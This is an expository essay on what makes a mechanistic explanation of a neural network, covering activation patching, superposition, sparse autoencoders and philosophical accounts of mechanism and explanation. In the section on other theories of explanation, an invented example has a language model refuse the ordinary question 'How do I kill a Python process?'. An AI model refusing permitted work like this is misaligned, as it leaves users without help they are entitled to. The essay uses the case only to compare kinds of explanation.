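# What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network

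## Networks, their parts and the experiments done on them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal processes behind its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function built from a very large number of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. An automatic training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers therefore choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers study the trained network and make claims such as "these few parts pick the name that completes the sentence". It is hard to settle what would make such a claim true and what evidence could show it.

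Anyone who runs a neural network can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again, so the difficulty of explaining networks does not come from a lack of access. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a neuroscience in which experimenters can record and alter any activity in a brain, and ask what work would remain before anyone could explain thought. People who study artificial networks are already in that position, limited only by computing power. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) reported in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog, even with all its weights and operations available.

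One argument is that if understanding requires a compact description, a network that has learned about a complicated world may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has a comparably short list of rules for Go. When the argument was made, attempts to shrink image classifiers had stalled at around 100,000 parameters, and the smaller versions were no easier for a person to follow. The argument is about whole networks, though, and most later work looks for a compact description of one behaviour at a time.

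In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, returned to a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that is active for both cars and cats. Researchers had long taken such neurons as a sign of tangled internals, but Cammarata argued that this one tracks a V shape common to both. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the argument little more than a hunch. Another sceptic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone yet understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

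### Weights, activations and attention heads

A network takes in numbers, which may stand for pixels or pieces of text, and passes them through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A neuron's output for a particular input is its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

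Modern language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

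Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one position to another. Some of a head's weights determine how strongly each position draws on the others, and the rest determine what the head copies across. An MLP layer consists of ordinary neurons and works on each position separately. After the final layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A component is any part defined by the architecture, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. Because heads only add to the stream, an experimenter can remove one head's contribution and let everything after it run as usual.

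### A network small enough to check by hand

The standard experiments are easiest to follow on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Whichever input is larger, one hidden neuron holds the difference and the other holds zero, so y is the distance between the two numbers. Training can produce this arrangement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with six hidden neurons to output the absolute values of three inputs. For each input x, the trained network had one neuron computing ReLU(x) and another computing ReLU(−x), up to a rescaling of the weights, and it added the two. Replacing x with x1 − x2 gives the distance network.

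Ablating a component means removing its contribution, in the simplest case by setting its activation to zero. An interchange intervention sets the activation to the value it has on a different input. Geiger and colleagues note that this operation is also called activation patching or resampling ablation.

| Input | What the experimenter does to h1 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
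| (3, 1) | ablates it (sets it to 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | patches in its value from (5, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 3) | nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | ablates it (sets it to 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | patches in its value from (5, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

On (3, 1), the ablation shows that the output depends on h1. The patch changes the output to 4, which is what the network gives for (5, 1), so h1 must carry the size of the difference and not just whether there is one.

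Ablating h1 on (1, 3) changes nothing, because h1 is already zero. Someone who tested only inputs like this would conclude that h1 has no effect. The patch on (1, 3) makes both hidden neurons positive at once, which no input can do, so it is unclear how much we can learn from the resulting 6 about how the network normally works.

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Some researchers use an average instead of zero. Suppose (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally common. The average of h1 is then 1, and holding h1 at 1 gives an output of 1 on (3, 1) and 3 on (1, 3). This test shows that h1 matters on (1, 3), although it does not matter there by the zero test.

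A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that someone holds responsible for one behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the network as a graph of nodes joined by weighted edges, and a circuit as a subgraph made up of some of those nodes and edges. If the behaviour is "give the distance when the first number is larger", then h1 and its connections are the whole circuit, because deleting h2 changes none of those outputs. The circuit for distances in general includes both neurons. A claim to have found a circuit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a behaviour and a range of inputs.

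The same two neurons are also in a larger network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. There the pair represents a yes-or-no variable for whether the two inputs are equal. The value is yes when h1 and h2 are the same, which happens only when both are zero. The weights into the pair and its activations are identical to those above, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the pair represents a distance or a test of equality.

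### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in large networks are often poor units of explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning they are active for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore talk about features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a network encodes in its activations.

It is hard to define "feature" more precisely. Elhage and colleagues, in their work on toy models, considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting features to what people can understand would exclude, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network uses but chemists have not discovered. They settled loosely on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Williams, Oldenburg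 and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that people use the word both for the internal vehicle (a neuron or a direction) and for the content it stands for (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge). What a network represents and which of its internal states represent it are separate questions that require separate experiments.

The usual assumption about vehicles is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give, a layer's activation vector h on input x is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

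h(x) ≈ ρ1(x)·w1 + ρ2(x)·w2 + … + ρd(x)·wd

Here ρj(x) is the strength of property j in the input, and wj is the direction assigned to that property. A property may be a complicated function of the input, and only the step from property strengths to activations has to be linear.

A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer encodes more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and a reading along one picks up traces of others. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks encode more features than they have dimensions, and that they can tolerate the overlap because most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the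 time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case of superposition, in which a single number, f1 − f2, stores two on-off features. ReLU(f1 − f2) recovers the first feature and ReLU(f2 − f1) recovers the second. These are the same functions that the hidden neurons of the distance network compute. The decoder is exact unless both features are on, when the stored number is zero and both appear to be off. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, the decoder captures about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder captures half, however rare the features are.

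Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but so would feature directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if two features each align with a different neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions remain perpendicular.

If features are overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this form, where x is now an activation vector:

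c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c1·f1 + c2·f2 + … + cn·fn

The rows of the matrix M are the directions f1 to fn, which together make up the dictionary, and b is a vector of constants that training also sets. There are usually more directions than x has entries. For Pythia-70M, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, a dictionary of twice that size has 1,024 directions. Other designs, including the one in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), use separate matrices for encoding and decoding. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

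loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and α sets its strength. Together they favour dictionaries that rebuild each activation vector from a few entries. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer entries, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

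This loss does not measure what the original network later does with x. Testing that requires interventions, which can be applied to dictionary entries as well as neurons. To patch a feature, Cunningham and colleagues computed its coefficient on another input, subtracted its current coefficient, and moved the activation vector by the difference along the feature's direction. They also ablated a feature that is active on certain apostrophes. This mainly lowered the score for a following "s", as in "let's", as expected if the model uses the feature to predict that letter.

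### What "mechanistic" means, and three questions to keep apart

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in work on vision networks at OpenAI. The point was to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The word then drifted. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four senses in circulation:

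- a narrow technical sense: research that finds the causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's intermediate states;
- a broad technical sense: any research that describes a network's internals;
- a narrow cultural sense: whatever comes out of the community that formed around this work, much of it drawn in by concern about AI safety;
- a broad cultural sense: all interpretability research.

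One popular guide to the field classed activation patching as mechanistic, but did not count the paper it credited with the technique as mechanistic work.

Some writers want a stricter usage, and one proposal accepts only a complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude many well-known findings, such as induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up what followed "A" earlier. Induction heads account for one step of the process but don't explain how the model recognises the repetition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal, falsifiable and about real structure in the model. The cultural senses are useful for knowing who did a piece of work but have no bearing on whether it is correct.

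Arguments about whether an explanation is correct tend to mix three questions: what is being explained, what would make the explanation true, and what evidence would show that it is true. The distance network is simple enough to show how these questions differ.

The claim that h1 produces the output is true if the phenomenon to be explained is the output when the first number is larger, but false if it is the output for every pair. Williams and colleagues stress that the search for a mechanism typically begins by specifying the phenomenon, which requires careful study of behaviour from the outside.

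Suppose the claim is that the network gets the distance by computing the two one-sided differences and adding them. Matching outputs are not enough to make this true, because a network that found the larger number, found the smaller and subtracted would give the same outputs. Something about the intermediate values must match too, but it is debatable which values must match and how to translate them into the terms of the explanation. More than one translation may be available, as the equality reading of h1 and h2 showed.

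Evidence can mislead even when the mechanism is obvious. Ablating h1 on the input (1, 3) had no effect, even though h1 is half of the mechanism. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. At the lowest level, a decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. At a higher level, intervening on the feature changes behaviour along the claimed path. At the highest, the account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Success at a low level does not guarantee success at a higher one. In the distance network, for example, a decoder can tell from the hidden layer which input is larger, because h1 is positive only when x1 is larger. But y does not depend on which input is larger, because it is the sum of h1 and h2 and stays the same if their values are exchanged.

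## What philosophers of science ask of a mechanistic explanation

"Mechanism" has been a technical term in the philosophy of biology since the 1990s, before interpretability researchers adopted it. The philosophers who gave it that meaning, called the new mechanists, studied cases from fields such as neuroscience and molecular biology. They noticed that biologists usually explain something by describing parts and what the parts do. Older theories held that scientists explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature, but the new mechanists observed that biologists seldom have such laws.

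### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation regularly produces a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Entities are the mechanism's parts, and activities are what those parts do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. Organisation includes the order and timing of the activities and the positions of the parts, since the signal would fail if the cells were too far apart.

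Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* gives a similar definition, in which the mechanism performs a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), later definitions drop both regularity and function, because some mechanisms work only once and others serve no purpose. They all still treat a mechanism as a mechanism for some phenomenon, and a part belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to that phenomenon.

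The distance network fits these definitions. Its entities are neurons, and their activities are subtracting, applying ReLU and adding. Its organisation lies in the signs of the weights, which are opposite for the two neurons. If both neurons computed ReLU(x1 − x2), the network would have the same kinds of entities and activities, but it would output twice the difference when the first number is larger and zero otherwise.

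All of this depends on what a cause is, and many new mechanists use the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account. On this account, X causes Y if an ideal intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is ideal if it changes X and affects Y only through X. To explain Y is to show how Y would have been different if its causes had been different. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) uses the example of a balloon that pops when heated with a hairdryer. The ideal gas law helps explain the pop because it shows how the volume of the gas depends on its temperature. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, since it just states that they do. Explaining the expansion requires describing how the gas molecules behave.

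A description of inputs and outputs that leaves out the internal causes is what Siegel and Craver call a phenomenal model. The formula y = |x1 − x2| is a phenomenal model of the distance network. It explains why the output rose from 2 to 4 when someone changed the first input from 3 to 5 and left the second at 1. It doesn't explain how the network obtains distances. A constitutive explanation, which explains what a system does by its present parts, has to give at least some information about those parts. (An etiological explanation gives a history instead, such as how training produced the weights.)

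### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

A description can name a mechanism's parts and still leave gaps. Machamer and colleagues write mechanisms as chains, A → B → C, and hold that a complete description gives the activity behind every arrow. Lindley Darden, one of those colleagues, uses the term "mechanism sketch" for a description with gaps that nobody can yet fill. Words such as "activates" or "inhibits" often hide these gaps. A mechanism schema, such as "DNA → RNA → protein", also leaves out detail, but scientists know how to fill it in. By this standard, "the head detects the repetition and boosts the right token" is a sketch until someone can say how the head does both.

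A description with no gaps can still be false. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the parts that do. In one how-possibly model of the distance network, the network finds the larger number, finds the smaller and subtracts, but it doesn't actually work that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the phrase "how-actually-enough", because how accurate a model needs to be depends on what people want to do with it.

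A well-known experiment shows how hard it can be to establish that a possible mechanism is the actual one. Rabiza recounts in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* how Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied neurons in Inception v1 that respond to curves. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families and traced the connections by which simple line detectors feed into curve detectors. Then they set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same plan. On the same artificial images, the handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Rabiza takes this as evidence that the plan reflects how the original works. But the rebuilding alone shows only that a network built to this plan can detect curves. The connections traced in Inception v1 itself are better evidence that it detects curves this way.

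Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing an explanation is. On the ontic view, the explanation of a phenomenon is the mechanism itself, which exists whether or not anyone describes it. On the epistemic view, an explanation is something people produce. Bechtel and Abrahamsen emphasise that scientists explain by presenting a model of the mechanism, often with diagrams and simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy plays down the dispute, saying that nobody on the ontic side denies that scientists use representations and that the two sides are often discussing different topics.

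The difference between the epistemic and ontic views is hard to ignore with neural networks, because anyone can print out every arithmetical step from a network's input to its output. The printout is accurate, leaves out no steps and even amounts to a proof that the network gives that output, yet almost nobody would learn anything from it. Someone who holds the epistemic view can say that it fails as an explanation because it produces no understanding, but someone who holds the ontic view needs another reason, usually relevance. Craver and Kaplan hold that a complete description would cover all and only the parts relevant to the phenomenon, and most of the printout may be irrelevant, so we need a way to tell which parts are relevant.

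### Does this attention head belong to the mechanism?

In 2007, Craver proposed a test he called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if it lies inside the system, some intervention on the part changes the phenomenon, and some intervention on the phenomenon changes what the part does.

Suppose we apply the test to an induction head as the candidate. The phenomenon is that after reading "A B" in a text, a model gives B a high score when A comes up again.

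1. Check that the head is inside the system. It is one of the components that the model runs between reading the text and scoring the next token, so it passes, as every other head would.
2. Intervene on the part. Run the model on the text, ablate the head and see whether the score for B falls.
3. Intervene on the phenomenon. Leave the head alone and change the text so that there is no longer a pattern to continue, for instance by replacing the earlier A with another letter. See whether the head stops attending to B.

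Step 3 reveals things that ablation does not. For example, a component might add the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text. Ablating it might ruin the score for B, along with most of the model's other predictions, but the component's activity would be the same with or without a pattern.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a head that fails them may still be part of the mechanism. Craver discusses parts that seem relevant but don't pass. A bigger problem for networks is that the test is too easy to pass, because it requires only that some intervention makes some difference. In a transformer, almost any edit to the text shifts the output of nearly every head a little, and almost any change to a head shifts the scores a little. Read literally, the test would count most of the model as part of the mechanism. Experimenters have to decide for themselves how large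 an effect must be to count.

Philosophers have mostly worried that interventions on a phenomenon are "fat-handed", meaning that they change more than one relevant thing at once. Felipe Romero raised this objection, and Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised it soon afterwards. An ideal intervention must change the effect only through the cause. But when the model continues a pattern, the work of its heads is part of that process, so nobody can start the whole process and then see whether it influences the heads. Craver agrees that wholes don't cause changes in their parts, yet his test relies on a concept of intervention from a theory of causation.

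The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Craver, Glennan and Povich now treat the test as a way of gathering evidence, and define a component as a part that lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output. On this view, step 3 shows that the text affects the head and step 2 shows that the head affects the score. Both are ordinary causal claims, and neither requires intervening on the whole. Baumgartner and Casini base a theory on the objection, arguing that if nobody can change the phenomenon without also changing some of its parts, the best explanation is that those parts make it up. Others leave out interventions and count a part as a component if it is a non-redundant member of some set of parts that is sufficient for the phenomenon. Two heads that do the same job would then both count as components, even though ablating either one alone changes nothing.

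For networks, the reply from Craver, Glennan and Povich seems good enough. The text, the head's output and the final score are separate sets of numbers, and the computer calculates them in that order. But the text might alter one aspect of the head's output while the score depends on another, in which case the head would pass both steps without carrying the pattern's effect to the score. An interchange intervention tests for this by running the model on the text with the pattern, but replacing the head's output with the output it had on the text without the pattern. If the score for B falls, at least some of the pattern's effect goes through this head.

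### Networks as mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They want researchers to coordinate their experiments and work out how the system functions as a whole. They criticize the habit of applying one explanation tool to one problem at a time, for example by highlighting the input features that mattered most to a classification.

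One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important region would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. This is a good argument for looking inside, but a weaker one for Kästner and Crook's larger claim that only insight into the whole system will let people anticipate its behaviour in new situations. The discovery concerned one type of neuron, and nobody needed an account of all of CLIP to make it.

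One can also reasonably ask whether a network is a mechanism at all. A neuron in a network is a number that the hardware computes by multiplying matrices, not an object on a chip, and strict mechanists want the physical details. Rabiza accepts that descriptions of networks are only mechanism sketches in this respect, since they deliberately leave out the hardware. They still limit what the hardware can be, because it must be able to keep the relevant states distinct and transform them by the right rules. The omission matters when, for example, a slow processor in a self-driving car causes an error. I can't see that it matters much for most questions about why a model gives one answer and not another.

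In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi turn the philosophers' requirements into a definition of the field. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself and not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling rules around it.
- It is ontic: the things it mentions are real. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" describes a causal process but fails, because there is no aether.
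- It is causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but gives no steps.
- It is falsifiable: some possible result would show that it is wrong.

The first condition excludes explanations that rely on a model's written reasoning, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it reflects the history of the field more than any principle. They also warn that we may learn little about groups of interacting agents from explanations of single models. Their ontic condition is stricter than many philosophers on the ontic side would require. They contrast ontic explanations with ones that use idealisations, but those philosophers usually accept an idealised model if it conveys something true about the mechanism.

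### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim, more boldly, that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call this the ur-explanation, an ideal account of what the model does on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. The larger-minus-smaller account of the distance network would fail by this measure.

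Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the claim with the no-miracles argument, which philosophers normally use to defend scientific realism. According to this argument, our best theories' success at predicting new things would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They first apply it to networks, arguing that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal states did not correspond to anything in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations, arguing that it would be a strange coincidence for an explanation to be far from the truth if it correctly predicted a network's activations layer by layer and interventions confirmed that those activations represent what the researchers say they do.

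The argument is more convincing about researchers' explanations, which make claims about each layer, so each correct prediction supports a particular claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic as an explanation that does well, and say that other accounts do less well when researchers substitute them for part of the model. A network's success on new data is much less specific evidence. It suggests that the network has picked up real regularities, but these could take the form of a few general rules or thousands of rough ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics.

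Ayonrinde and Jaburi further conclude that there is only one ur-explanation, but I don't think their argument establishes this. The distance and equality readings of h1 and h2 both fit every activation, as does the full printout of the arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the printout because it is neither compact nor illuminating, but they also say that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it. A network contains a mechanism, which people can describe well or badly. In the ontic sense, that mechanism is itself an explanation, so a network contains an explanation in the same way a kidney does. It remains open whether one description of the mechanism is privileged over the others.

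### Which parts, and how much detail?

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the new mechanists have never said what makes one description of a mechanism better than another. Her example is a nerve cell that responds to neurotransmitter by releasing its own. The textbook explanation mentions receptors, channels and the flow of ions. Franklin-Hall gives three bad explanations, each of which truthfully describes the cell as organised parts that change in regular ways. All three have obvious counterparts in a transformer.

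| Error | In the nerve cell | A counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | citing a vibration of the membrane that accompanies the signal but has no effect on it | citing a neuron that is active whenever the model gives some answer but has no effect on the answer |
| Carving | dividing the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the next | dividing the layers into four consecutive blocks |
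| Zooming | describing every atom | describing every multiplication |

New mechanists would reject all three, but Franklin-Hall finds that their stated criteria don't exclude the quarter-cells. Craver requires that a real component have a stable set of properties, exist under normal conditions, and be something scientists can detect in several independent ways and use to change other things. A quarter of a nerve cell meets all of these requirements. It also passes the mutual manipulability test, because exposing the cell to neurotransmitter changes each quarter, and changing a quarter can change what the cell releases. New mechanists could say that the right parts are the ones that scientists in the field accept, but then the philosopher is only reporting what scientists do. Interpretability doesn't even have a settled practice to report, since researchers variously use neurons, heads, layers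 and features.

Full access to a network does deal with the causation error. If someone suspects that a neuron is idle, they can set it to other values and see whether the answer changes. It does nothing for carving, and arguably makes the problem worse, because experimenters can measure and manipulate any combination of activations they like. In the distance network, define two new quantities:

s = h1 + h2

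d = h1 − h2

Together, s and d contain exactly the same information as h1 and h2. If we describe the network by its neurons, it has two parts with equal roles in producing the output, but if we describe it by s and d, then s is the output and d has no effect on it. On the input (3, 1), for example, both s and d are 2. Changing d to 0 while keeping s at 2 makes both neurons 1, and the output is still 2. Both descriptions give the same result for every possible experiment, so no amount of access to the network would let us choose between them.

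Still, one reason to prefer the neurons here is that the network applies ReLU to each one separately, which is how it turns two signed differences into a distance. A description that begins with s takes the distance as given, so it omits how the network computed it. Facts about how a network computes can therefore sometimes favour one way of dividing it into parts, even when experiments on the finished activations can't. This helps less with the residual stream, where the layers mostly read and write through matrices and no set of directions is so obviously preferable.

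On zooming, Franklin-Hall points out that new mechanists think describing a system's parts improves an explanation, so they need to say why describing the parts of those parts, and so on down to the lowest level, would not improve it further. Someone who believes that the most detailed explanation is always the best can say that scientists stop earlier only because human minds are too weak. Neural networks are unusual because people already have a complete description of the lowest level. People still look for something else, so that description is not what they want, but this doesn't show whether it is a poor explanation or they are just unable to grasp it.

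Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for the purpose at hand, and should give up the search for a single correct division. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and a part at one level can be a whole mechanism at the level below. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a similar remark by Dmitry Vaintrob, that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

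On this view, Franklin-Hall is right that the idea of a mechanism does not by itself pick out the parts, but experiments can answer the questions that replace hers. Four blocks of layers may be good parts for someone who wants to know how deep in the network an answer first appears, but probably not for someone who wants to remove one behaviour and leave the rest alone, because each block contributes to nearly everything the model does.

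## What other theories of explanation would accept

Mechanists explain something by describing its parts and what they do. Other philosophers have held that an explanation should show why we should have expected an event, or bring many facts under a few patterns, or give a particular person the information they asked for. We can compare these standards using an invented case in which a language model refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", an ordinary question about stopping a program. Interpretability researchers might explain the refusal in any of four common ways.

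| Kind of explanation | What it might look like here |
|---|---|
| Saliency scores | "kill" has a high score and "Python" a low one |
| Counterfactual | if the user had written "stop" instead of "kill", the model would have answered |
| Surrogate (a simpler model fitted to the first one's outputs) | a short list of weighted words that predicts 90% of the model's decisions to refuse or answer |
| Circuit | certain attention heads carry information from "kill" to the end of the request, where later layers raise the score for "Sorry" |

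### Deducing the refusal

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the account of explanation that most later theorists react to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. This is the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). The deduction shows that, given the law and the circumstances, we should have expected the event.

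The surrogate does best by this standard. If the model refused every request containing "kill", we could deduce the refusal from that regularity and the wording of the request. Hempel also accepted explanations from statistical laws if they made the event highly probable, so a regularity with some exceptions might do. It is less clear whether the regularity is a law. Hempel counted the expansion of heated gases as a law and the baldness of everyone on a certain school board as a coincidence, but he never found a satisfactory way to define the difference. A regularity about "kill" is probably not a coincidence, but it concerns a single model and could disappear with the next update. The other three explanations don't let us deduce the refusal unless someone describes the circuit in enough detail to calculate its output.

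The best-known objection involves a flagpole. We can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this explains the length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle and the same laws, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, if the model refuses all requests containing "kill" and no others, we can deduce from a refusal that the request contained the word, but the refusal doesn't explain why the user wrote it.

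Irrelevant premises are also a problem. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. Similarly, if our user had written "please", someone could explain the refusal by citing the true rule that the model refuses all polite requests containing "kill", even though the politeness made no difference.

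Philip Kitcher tried to solve these problems by comparing whole sets of deductions. On his account, explanatory deductions belong to the set that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. We already explain the sizes of objects by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern, in which we derive sizes from shadows, would give us no new conclusions. If it replaced the first pattern, we would lose our conclusions about the many objects that have no shadow to measure.

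Eric Barnes objected that Kitcher's account fails for theories that work equally well in both directions of time. With Newton's laws, one can derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both patterns use the same kinds of premises and give equally many conclusions, but we ordinarily think that only the first explains anything. Networks are an easier case for Kitcher. Anyone with the weights can calculate the model's reply from the request, but many requests get the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that", so nobody can recover the request from it.

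Unificationists also have a reason to be dissatisfied with a circuit for a single prompt. If researchers need a new circuit for every refused request, they have as many patterns as refusals. If the same few heads turned up in refusals about weapons, drugs and Python processes, each circuit would explain more, even if it were no more accurate.

### Refused rather than what?

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that such accounts leave out the person asking. On his view, a why-question has three parts: the fact to be explained, a set of alternatives to contrast it with, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of information counts as an answer. "Why is this conductor warped?" might mean "why this one and not that one?" or "why now and not before?" The relevance relation can also vary, since one person may want to know what bent the conductor and another what purpose its shape serves.

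The question "Why did the model refuse?" is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the refusal is being compared with. The user probably wants to know why the model refused this wording when it would have answered a similar one, and the counterfactual explains that. A developer may want to know why this version refused when the previous one answered. Both versions received the word "kill", so the word doesn't explain the difference, but a change in the training data might.

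Van Fraassen required an answer to be true, to make the fact more probable relative to the alternatives, and to compare well with competing answers. Saliency maps can fail this test. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they can't explain why a network would choose one label over the other. In our example, "kill" might have scored just as high if the model had answered, because `kill` is also a command that stops a process.

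Counterfactual explanations contrast what happened with what would have happened under different conditions. This makes them popular for explaining decisions about people, as in "had your income been higher, you would have received the loan". Sullivan (2024) notes in *SIDEs* that their proponents say they can't be false, because they come from running the model. But someone has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to report. For example, more than one change to a prompt might have led the model to answer, such as the user mentioning that they were a programmer. A counterfactual about something the person can't change may explain a decision without helping them reverse it.

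Van Fraassen went further and suggested that even the direction of explanation depends on people's interests. In his story, someone built a tower to a particular height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and the shadow's length then seems to explain the tower's height. The obvious reply is that the builder's earlier wish, not the shadow, caused the height. Similarly, "the model refused in order to prevent violence" at best describes what its developers wanted when they trained it.

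One can accept the point about contrasts without accepting this last step. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez makes the related argument that explanatory methods lack a well-defined goal until we know what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision.

### Useful falsehoods and the dispute over surrogates

Hempel and van Fraassen both required explanations to be true, but scientists often explain things with assumptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they never interacted. Philosophers including Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and Henk de Regt think such idealisations can help people understand. According to Brain Inspired's podcast page *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, de Regt thinks understanding depends on the context and on a person's skills, and doesn't require a true theory.

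Potochnik's example is a model of vampire bats, which feed neighbours that have failed to find a meal. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false of real bats, but they remove the effects of chance and of mixing genes, which makes it easier to see how returning favours can benefit the bats that do it.
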